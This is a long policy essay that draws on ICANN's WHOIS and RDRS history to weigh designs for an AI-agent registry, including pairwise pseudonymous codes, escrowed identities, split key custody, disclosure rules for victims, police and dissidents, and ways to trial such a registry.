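### Why registrars left

When the pilot began, participating registrars managed 51% of generic domain names. Their share rose to 60% in February 2025 but had fallen to 46% by the end of the pilot. Tucows left in March 2025, and ten registrars from two other large groups followed in June (Murphy, 2025, *RDRS may not be dead*).

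Tucows complained that a fifth of its recent requests had been sent to the wrong place, often by customers who wanted help with their own accounts. The service had no way to forward these requests, so they counted as denials. Tucows also objected that ICANN was receiving personal and commercial data it shouldn't have.

Tucows runs its own request channel and had disclosed data in about 61% of 6,216 requests since 2018. In the first quarter of 2026, the share rose to 80% of 118 requests, according to OpenSRS (2026), a Tucows brand. This suggests registrars can approve far more requests than they did through the pilot. But Tucows charges regular commercial users at least $3,000 a year, which it describes as cost recovery, and people who pay that much probably prepare their requests more carefully. Domain Brief also warns that the two sets of figures cover different periods and use different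 methods.

ICANN's service was free to use, but Murphy calculated that it cost $666 per request, or $3,181 per approved request. Murphy added half the development costs to the operating costs of the first ten months and divided the total by the first year's requests.

People who wanted the data had their own complaints. Some commenters on the GNSO committee's report said that registrars' decisions were inconsistent and their review process opaque. In the National Law Review, lawyers on the requestors' side wrote that some registrars seemed to be deliberately undermining the pilot so that SSAD would never be built. The ICANN Business Constituency's *BC Comment on RDRS Policy Alignment Analysis* (2025) calls the service "marginally helpful" in routing requests but not a proven success.

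The low number of requests is therefore hard to interpret. Registrars can argue that few people need the data, and Tucows's own figures partly support this. Its yearly total fell from just over 2,000 requests in 2018 to just under 500 in 2025, according to OpenSRS's *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)*, though one requestor caused much of the early surge. Requestors can reply that people stop asking when they expect a refusal.

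Researchers could test part of this by registering a few hundred domain names with volunteers' details and sending every registrar the same well-documented request. If some registrars approved nearly all the requests and others almost none, that would suggest the outcome depends more on the registrar's attitude than on the law.

### Where access stands now

The Goldstein Report notes that ICANN has kept the request service running for up to two more years, until December 2027. On 12 March 2026, ICANN's board formally declined to adopt the SSAD design. The GNSO Council insists that the decision did not discard the idea, and a team is due to propose changes by February 2027. The board has asked the team to consider requiring every registrar to take part, covering proxy services that registrars own, setting deadlines for urgent requests, and verifying the identity of police first and other groups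 later.

A permanent Registration Data Policy took effect in August 2025. Registrars normally have up to 30 days to respond to a request for hidden data, even if they don't take part in the request service (Murphy, *Cops get special Whois access rights*, 2026). Enforcement has been modest so far. ICANN's *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026) reports that it received 77 complaints about such requests in the seven months to March 2026. ICANN closed 47 as out of scope, some because the person complaining had not shown that they had asked the registrar, and opened investigations in 26 cases.

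The request service would be unlikely to help the family that lost €2,000 to the bogus travel agency. If the agency had an ordinary generic domain name, its registrar would have a 46% chance of being in the service. At the pilot's approval rate of 29%, the family would have about a 13% chance of getting the registrant's details through the service. If the registrar did not take part, they could write to it directly, but it could consider the request for a month and then refuse it. Even if they got a name and address, the swindler might have made them up.

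### Twenty-four hours, once the police can prove who they are

Some requests can't wait 30 days. If somebody uses a website to threaten a bombing, police may need the registrant's details the same day. ICANN's policy-makers agreed in 2019 that urgent requests should have a separate deadline, but spent years arguing about its length. Governments objected to an early draft that counted in business days, because a request made on a Friday night could then wait until Monday. In June 2024 ICANN's board said that urgent requests needed answers within minutes or hours.

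Registrars worried about who would be sending the requests. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had handed over customers' data the year before to criminals who posed as police and sent forged emergency requests. A short deadline makes this kind of fraud easier because staff have less time to check.

In October 2024, governments proposed handling the deadline for urgent requests and the identity checks as two parallel projects (Sinha, 2026, *Urgent Requests Follow-up*). A year later, ICANN suggested in its *Proposed Timeline for Urgent Requests for Lawful Disclosure of Nonpublic Registration Data* (2025) that registrars acknowledge an urgent request within two hours. On 12 May 2026, ICANN changed its policy to require a response within 24 hours (ICANN, 2026). The deadline applies to requests involving imminent threats to life, serious injury, threats to critical infrastructure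 or child exploitation.

The deadline is not yet in force because it applies only to requestors whose identity has been verified, and no system exists to verify them. CircleID's *ICANN to Test FBI and INTERPOL Authentication Systems* reports that ICANN planned to start testing in December 2026 whether login systems run by the FBI and INTERPOL could verify requestors. The tests will not involve real requests. Verification will not entitle an officer to the data, because the registrar must still judge each request under the law.

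The delay has been hard to justify, but the registrars were right about the need to verify requesters' identities. RDRS let anyone tick a box marked "law enforcement" without proof. By June 2025, registrars had also downgraded 140 requests from expedited to standard and upgraded none. This suggests that requesters and registrars disagree about what counts as an emergency, though it doesn't prove that the downgraded requests were trivial.

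An agent registry would face the same problem more often, because an agent can empty bank accounts at any hour. Fraud against one family would not meet ICANN's definition of urgent, no matter how quickly the family was losing money.

### What European law asks for now

The EU, whose privacy law closed most of WHOIS, has since legislated to make parts of it more useful. Article 28 of its NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, adopted in 2022, covers both registries and the companies that sell domain names. Member states must require them to:

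- keep accurate and complete data, including the registrant's name, e-mail address and telephone number
- have procedures for verifying it, and publish those procedures
- publish registration data that is not personal
- reply within 72 hours to lawful and properly justified requests for access

These duties give registrars a legal basis for collecting the data, which ICANN could not offer the judges in the EPAG case. They also set a much shorter deadline than the 30 days ICANN allows for ordinary requests. But a registrar can still reply with a refusal, and the directive works through national laws, which many governments passed late. It does not define exactly how registrars should verify a name, so a registrar in one country may ask for an identity document while a registrar in another only sends a test e-mail.

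The directive has already changed what some country-code registries publish. Germany's registry has shown companies' details since December 2025, and Austria's was due to follow on 1 October 2026, according to Domain Brief's *Bei der Unterscheidung juristischer Personen bleibt vorerst alles beim Alten*. In May 2026, the chair of ICANN's governmental committee asked for the same rule to apply to generic endings. The board replied in August that its policy would not change, but promised guidance and new data fields that would let registrars mark an entry as a company or a person. The board had approved those measures in March 2022, and work on them had still not begun.

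The governments have the better argument on this point. A shop's customers have a strong interest in knowing which company runs it, and the company has little claim to privacy about its own name. Sole traders are a harder case, since their business address may also be their home.

### Purpose, accuracy and the order of events

In 2006, the GNSO Council voted to define the purpose of WHOIS narrowly, as letting people contact somebody who could fix a technical problem with a domain name. Police, trademark owners and several governments objected because the definition left out their uses, and ICANN never based its rules on it. Twelve years later, ICANN had to explain to European regulators why it needed each piece of data, and its community still disagreed about what WHOIS was for. In July 2018, the European Data Protection Board told ICANN not to confuse its own purposes with other people's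 interest in the data.

The founders of an agent registry could state its purpose, such as identifying who is responsible when an agent causes harm, and then check whether each data field serves that purpose. The responsible party's legal name would pass easily, but the home address of the engineer who wrote the agent's instructions probably would not.

WHOIS records were often inaccurate even when anyone could inspect them. In 2010, researchers at NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, checked 1,419 records for ICANN and tried to reach the registrants. Only 23% of the records met their strictest standard, which required a working address and confirmation from the registrant. Since 2013 ICANN has required registrars to check that a customer's e-mail address or telephone number works, but a fraudster with a working e-mail address can pass that check.

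ICANN later ran regular checks on samples of public records, but suspended the checks in 2018 when most of the details were no longer public. A group that began studying accuracy in 2021 soon got stuck on how to measure the accuracy of data that ICANN could not see. Hiding the records had made their errors harder to find. An agent registry that plans to keep owners' names private should therefore, from the start, have an independent auditor check a random sample of its records.

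ICANN also negotiated access too late. Before May 2018, registrars needed a way to avoid fines and WHOIS users still had the data, so each side had something to trade. Afterwards, registrars had most of what they wanted and lost little from delay. The first fixed time limits for answering disclosure requests came into force more than seven years later. The founders of an agent registry will have much more leverage before they accept the first entry, because they can still make a disclosure deadline a condition of registering.

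## How an agent could be traceable without being public

Before the founders of an agent registry set a deadline for disclosure, they have to decide what the registry collects about an owner, what anyone can look up, and who may obtain the rest and on what proof. Under the old WHOIS, these were hardly separate choices because registrars published nearly everything they collected.

The registry must first choose what information to collect, which limits what it can later disclose. If it never asks for a home address, nobody can steal the address from it, but a court can't obtain it there either. To pursue the bogus travel agency, the family that lost €2,000 needs a legal name, an address where a court can send papers, and a record of how both were checked. The public could manage with less, such as whether an entry exists, whether it is active, and how thoroughly the owner was checked.

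### A different code for each shop

Hadfield and colleagues base their proposal on pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which are codes that differ for each relying party and that only the registry can link to a responsible party. They compare such an identifier to a number plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets people with good reason trace the owner. However, a car shows the same plate everywhere, so anyone with enough cameras can follow it. An agent's code changes from one relying party to the next, so it can't be used to follow the agent in this way.

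Hadfield and colleagues don't explain how to produce the codes, but login services on the web have used similar ones for years. Suppose a woman called Ines registers her shopping agent. The registry checks who she is, opens a numbered record for her, and leaves her name and address with a neutral third party, in what Hadfield and colleagues call a data escrow. When her agent first visits a pharmacy, the registry computes

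code = H(secret key, Ines's record number, the pharmacy's domain name)

where H is a keyed hash, a function whose results look random to anyone without the key. The result might begin 8F2K. The same inputs always give the same result, so the pharmacy can recognise a returning customer's agent, or refuse one that has caused trouble. For a bookshop the domain name is different, and the code might begin Q7TD.

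Ines's agent buys insulin from the pharmacy and downloads a guide to divorce from the bookshop. A data broker then buys both customer lists and looks for people who appear on both. It finds 8F2K on one and Q7TD on the other, with nothing to connect them.

A month later the agent buys €900 of glucose sensors on credit and nobody pays. The pharmacy takes the code and the signed purchase order to court, and the court orders the registry to identify 8F2K. The registry finds the record, the escrow holder releases the name and address, and the pharmacy can sue Ines. The pharmacy learns nothing about the divorce guide, because the court order covers only one code. Hadfield and colleagues would allow disclosure only through due process of law, after an agent has caused harm.

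Most purchases would never get that far, and a shop could choose how much to check. It could ignore identity, confirm that a code is genuine, or ask for parts of an "agent profile", such as what the agent may do and who authorised it. The proposed profile also names the person the agent acts for, so the registry would have to restrict access to that part, or the codes would not protect anyone.

The example depends on Ines downloading the book. If both shops had delivered to her flat or charged the same card, the broker could have matched those details. It could also match the cryptographic key her agent uses to sign orders, so the agent needs a different key for each shop. Pairwise codes stop a registry from creating another way to track people, but they don't remove the existing ways.

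The registry could also become the best place to spy on Ines. If every shop asked it to confirm her code at every purchase, it would hold a record of her shopping. It could avoid this by giving her agent a signed statement, valid for a day, that shops can check without contacting the registry. The registry would still show that she had a code for the pharmacy, but not whether she had bought anything there.

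Founders would also have to decide whether to compute codes from the owner's record, as here, or from each agent's. If each agent had its own code, a swindler banned by a shop could return the same day with a new agent. A code for each owner seems better, although a company with 500 agents would need a way to tell them apart.

### Three other designs

In *What a verified agent is, and why it matters* (Nemethi, 2026), the founder of the Agent Community writes that accountability should be "discoverable", while the owner's identity stays private until it is needed by "a counterparty in a dispute, an insurer, or a court". A court can hear both sides before it decides, but anyone who has dealt with an agent can start a dispute, so the .agent contract would have to say what a counterparty must prove to learn the owner's identity. A .agent name is also the same for everyone the agent deals with,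 so two shops could compare their records of it.

NANDA, a project led from MIT, offers privacy to people who look up an agent, but the document they read is public. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) describe an index with a record of at most 120 bytes for each agent. The record points to AgentFacts, a signed document that describes the agent. Their example gives the name and country of the company that provides the agent. A second link, which they call "private", can lead to a copy on somebody else's server, so that a reader doesn't have to reveal their interest to the agent's owner. They expect this to add 30 to 60 milliseconds. They leave procedures for disputes to future work.

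Groundmark relies on identity services that vouch for an agent's operator. Noss and Jeftovic (2026), in *Groundmark Attestation Framework and Identity Service Provider Profile*, define four levels of assurance:

- Level 0 shows only that the sender controls a domain name.
- Level 1 shows that a service has confirmed a real operator, who accepts responsibility for the agent.
- Level 2 confirms one fact, such as that the operator is over 18, without giving a date of birth.
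- Level 3 meets a named legal standard, such as Canada's rules against money laundering.

The operator's name is optional at Level 1, and Noss and Jeftovic expect most transactions to need only Level 0. They acknowledge that shops can link an agent's visits through its domain name, so they suggest using a separate subdomain for each shop. That wouldn't help Ines much, because pharmacy.ines.example and books.ines.example obviously have the same owner. Their companion draft, *DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (2026), offers individuals a better option. They can use a provider's domain, in an arrangement similar to a WHOIS proxy, and Ines's subdomain would then be one among thousands. But the provider would decide when to name her, and victims have had little success getting WHOIS proxies to name their customers.

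| Design | What the public can see | Who holds a private owner's name | Who may obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise identifiers | At most a code made for one shop | Registry or escrow holder | Someone with a legal order, after harm |
| .agent, as proposed | The name, and that someone is accountable | The registry or outside verifiers | A counterparty, an insurer or a court |
| NANDA | A description, with the provider's name in the example | Not specified | Not specified |
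| Groundmark | The domain, and which service vouched for what | Identity service or hosting provider | Not specified |

### A fraud victim

The family should have the easiest case, but due process could defeat it. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court for permission to subpoena whoever holds the name. Under a ruling published on FindLaw, a court must cancel a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, and it can keep information from the public if disclosure would cause a particular harm. These protections are sensible, but arguing about them would probably cost more than €2,000 in legal fees.

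European privacy law lets a registry disclose an owner's name without a court order if the victim's legitimate interest outweighs the owner's privacy, but doesn't require it to. The registry's contract with owners could require disclosure in such cases and let an independent reviewer decide whether the victim's interest prevails. The identity company human.tech already does something similar under its *Disclosure Conditions*. It encrypts a person's name and date of birth and discloses them only under rules the person accepted in advance.

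The reviewer could look at the family's receipt and bank statement and forward the claim to the travel agency. If the agency refunded the money within a week, its name could stay private. Otherwise, the family would get the agency's name and an address so they could sue. An honest owner with a reason to hide could settle a small claim without being exposed, and a swindler would gain little by staying silent.

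Under Nemethi's wording, the family would qualify as a counterparty in a dispute. With NANDA, if the agency had published its true name, the family might not need to ask for it. With Groundmark, the outcome would depend on the identity service's terms.

Someone who learns the owner's name might still lack the evidence to win a lawsuit. ComplexDiscovery points out that if courts treat the user as the party that visited a site, as in the Amazon case, a company outside the lawsuit may hold the agent's instructions and the records of what it did. The registry should tell a successful claimant who holds those records, as well as who owns the agent.

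### A foreign police force

Suppose Brazilian police are investigating the agency, and the registry is in Germany. A German court or prosecutor would normally decide, under German law and the Budapest Convention.

Some countries have faster routes. Since August 2026, an EU regulation has let authorities in one member state order service providers in another to identify a customer within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. It expressly covers domain registries, registrars and proxy services. A second protocol to the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in 2022, provides for direct requests for domain registration data between countries that have ratified it. A registry built on domain names would fit these rules fairly easily. A registry that issued its own codes might argue that the rules didn't apply to it, so its founders should accept equivalent duties in its contracts.

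Nemethi doesn't offer to settle conflicts between countries. In *Our San Francisco Kickoff* (2026), Nemethi writes that "we are not the police" and suggests reserving names such as eu.agent until the place they refer to has real rules for agents. The same post reports that Estonia had launched an identity scheme for agents. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes an earlier stage, a decision to develop "AI ID codes" for agents that act within set limits. A state that ran such a register could quickly answer questions from its own police. It would also hold a list of its citizens' agents, which a government that persecutes its critics could use against them.

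### A government looking for a dissident

A dissident living abroad might use an agent to post news from home. His government could accuse him of fraud, obtain an order from one of its own courts and send it to the registry. Nemethi's phrase "a court" doesn't exclude this order. The contract should therefore require a decision by a judge in the country where the name's holder is based. That judge could refuse if the conduct wasn't a crime there, and the Budapest Convention also lets a country refuse to help with a political offence.

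The government might try to get a record without going to court. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about its critics' accounts. No registry employee should be able to open a record alone.

Even a nameless identifier can expose the dissident if it never changes. Drake calls the permanent identifier in his system "intentionally a strong correlator". The government could use such an identifier to collect everything the agent had posted, then search the posts for a careless detail about its owner. If the agent used pairwise codes, the government would find a different code on each site, though the dissident's writing style might still identify him.

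It would be safer not to require registration for speech. A forum needs an agent owner's name much less than a shop that sells on credit does. Hadfield and colleagues would let a website ignore identity, and Noss and Jeftovic treat anonymous agents as a normal use of Groundmark.

### A rival mapping a competitor's agents

A supermarket might want to know how many agents a competitor runs and which suppliers those agents visit. It has no legal right to a list, and trade secret law may protect the competitor. But if the registry's public search returns every agent under one owner, the supermarket can get the list without permission.

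The public log in ANS would make such a survey fairly easy, since it records each registered version of each agent. Raskar and colleagues leave open whether outsiders may copy NANDA's index in bulk, but they let a company list just a pointer to its own private registry. In Groundmark, a company that knows the domain of a competitor's agent can see which identity service vouched for it and what kind of fact the service confirmed. Pairwise codes protect the competitor best, because even two suppliers that pooled their records couldn't match its codes.

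The supermarket could instead buy something from one of the competitor's agents and invent a dispute. Under a loose reading of Nemethi's standard, this might be enough to get the owner's name. The reviewer should reject complaints without evidence of loss, and the registry should fine anyone who fabricates a complaint. Even a justified complaint should reveal only who owns the agent involved, not which other agents that owner has.

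### A list worth stealing

All four of these people would be interested in a stolen copy of the registry, as would criminals, who could use it to target rich owners or impersonate them. Nemethi doesn't want the Agent Community to become "the largest pile of personal data", and would let outside verifiers do much of the checking. If each verifier kept its own list, any one theft would do less damage, but someone harmed by an agent would need to know which verifier to approach.

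Registries can also divide the information among several organizations. Concordium runs a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, and ties each agent on it to a verified person or business. Concordium's *Identity Without Surveillance by Design* explains that identity providers hold people's records, while three independent law firms hold shares of the key that links an account to its owner. At least two of the firms must cooperate before anyone can make the link.

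For example, the secret could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each firm knowing a different point elsewhere on the line. One firm alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through its point could cross the axis at any height. If two firms combine their points, they can draw the line and find the secret.

If each firm has an independent 5% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, the chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The thief would also need the identity provider's records. The risk could be much higher if all three firms used the same software with the same flaw. A thief who stole only the identity provider's records would get customers' personal details, but not the links to their agents.

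Splitting the key also slows down legitimate requests. According to Concordium's *Identity disclosure processes*, investigators need a court order from each law firm's own jurisdiction. Using three firms in three countries would protect the dissident well, but the Brazilian police would have to persuade courts in two of those countries, and the family could hardly afford to start the process. A registry could sensibly use split custody for individuals who buy or publish things, and a quicker procedure for businesses that take money from the public.

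Concordium's *When the System Is Asked to Open* also shows why the scope of a court order matters. When investigators start from a known person, the process gives them the full list of that person's accounts. A court investigating one unpaid purchase shouldn't get Ines's whole shopping history.

### False names

A false entry can do more harm than no entry, because people act on it. Suppose a shop deals with 1,000 agents, 20 of which belong to swindlers, and allows each agent €100 of credit. If the swindlers never pay, the shop loses an average of €2 per agent. A registry then turns away 15 of the swindlers' agents, and the shop trusts the remaining 985 agents enough to raise their limit to €1,000. The average loss rises to about €5, so the shop is worse off even though the registry caught most of the swindlers' agents.

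A swindler may also register under a real person's name, and that person could then face a police search. If the entry had been left empty, the police would at least have known to look elsewhere.

The obvious response is to improve checks at registration. An identity service can look a company up in the official register and send a letter to the address listed there. Groundmark's rule that services must disclose their checks is useful, but Noss and Jeftovic accept that no cryptography can detect a service that lies about them, so they want audits. They also warn that software shouldn't rely on the display name an operator chooses, because a service may not check whether it is misleading.

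Checks go out of date too. Companies close, and swindlers buy dormant ones with clean records. Nemethi wants verification to continue after registration, with a way to switch off names that no longer qualify. A registry could also make verifiers pay part of a victim's loss if they skipped a check they claimed to have made. That would give them a better reason to be careful than the threat to their reputation.

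### Companies and people

Companies have a weaker claim to privacy than Ines does, and most countries already publish company names in official registers. A registry could therefore show the company behind an agent to anyone who enters the agent's identifier. It should not let people search from a company to all its agents, because that would reveal how many agents the company runs, which is commercially sensitive.

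Sorting a registry's owners into companies and people creates awkward cases besides sole traders. A small human rights group may be a registered company with good reason to hide, and a swindler would register as a private person to stay hidden.

The agent's activity is probably a better test. Since 2000, EU law has required businesses that sell online to give customers their name and geographic address. A private entry for the bogus travel agency would have given the family less information than that law already requires. The registry should show a business name for any agent that sells to the public, but an owner whose agent buys or publishes for a private person should be able to keep their name hidden.

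The EU's AI Act also assigns some responsibility. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system takes on the provider's duties, as a reader noted in a comment on AI Frontiers. But most shopping agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk, and the rule doesn't help a victim who can't identify the company.

### What trials would have to measure

As with cooperation between national registers, a trial should measure how long a victim takes to reach somebody a court can summon. It should report the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median, which can hide long delays. It should also count wrong names separately from refusals, because a victim loses more time by suing the wrong person than by getting no answer.

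The trial should measure wrongful disclosures as well as speed, because a registry that named every owner to anyone who asked would also be fast. Organisers should mix genuine requests with improper ones, such as forged police emails, invented disputes and a foreign order against a fictional dissident. If 300 improper requests all failed, observers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar requests would succeed. A registry that received 5,000 such requests a year could still expose nearly 50 people, so the trial would need to be larger before anyone relied on the registry to protect dissidents.

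Staged requests can't reveal every mistake. The registry should also tell each owner about a disclosure once this would no longer harm an investigation, because owners who learn of it only from a newspaper can't contest it in time. Outside reviewers should reread a random sample of decisions.

Two further tests would check the design itself. In the first, several shops would pool everything they knew about volunteers' agents, including delivery addresses and payment details, and try to match them. If they matched 90% of the customers, pairwise codes would give people very little privacy in practice. In the second, testers would try to register under false names, using the kinds of documents that criminals can buy.

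The organisers should run the same set of requests twice, once with a single holder of the names and once with split custody. If splitting custody added two days and prevented most wrongful disclosures, it would be well worth the delay. A four-month delay might suit the dissident, but few fraud victims would wait that long.
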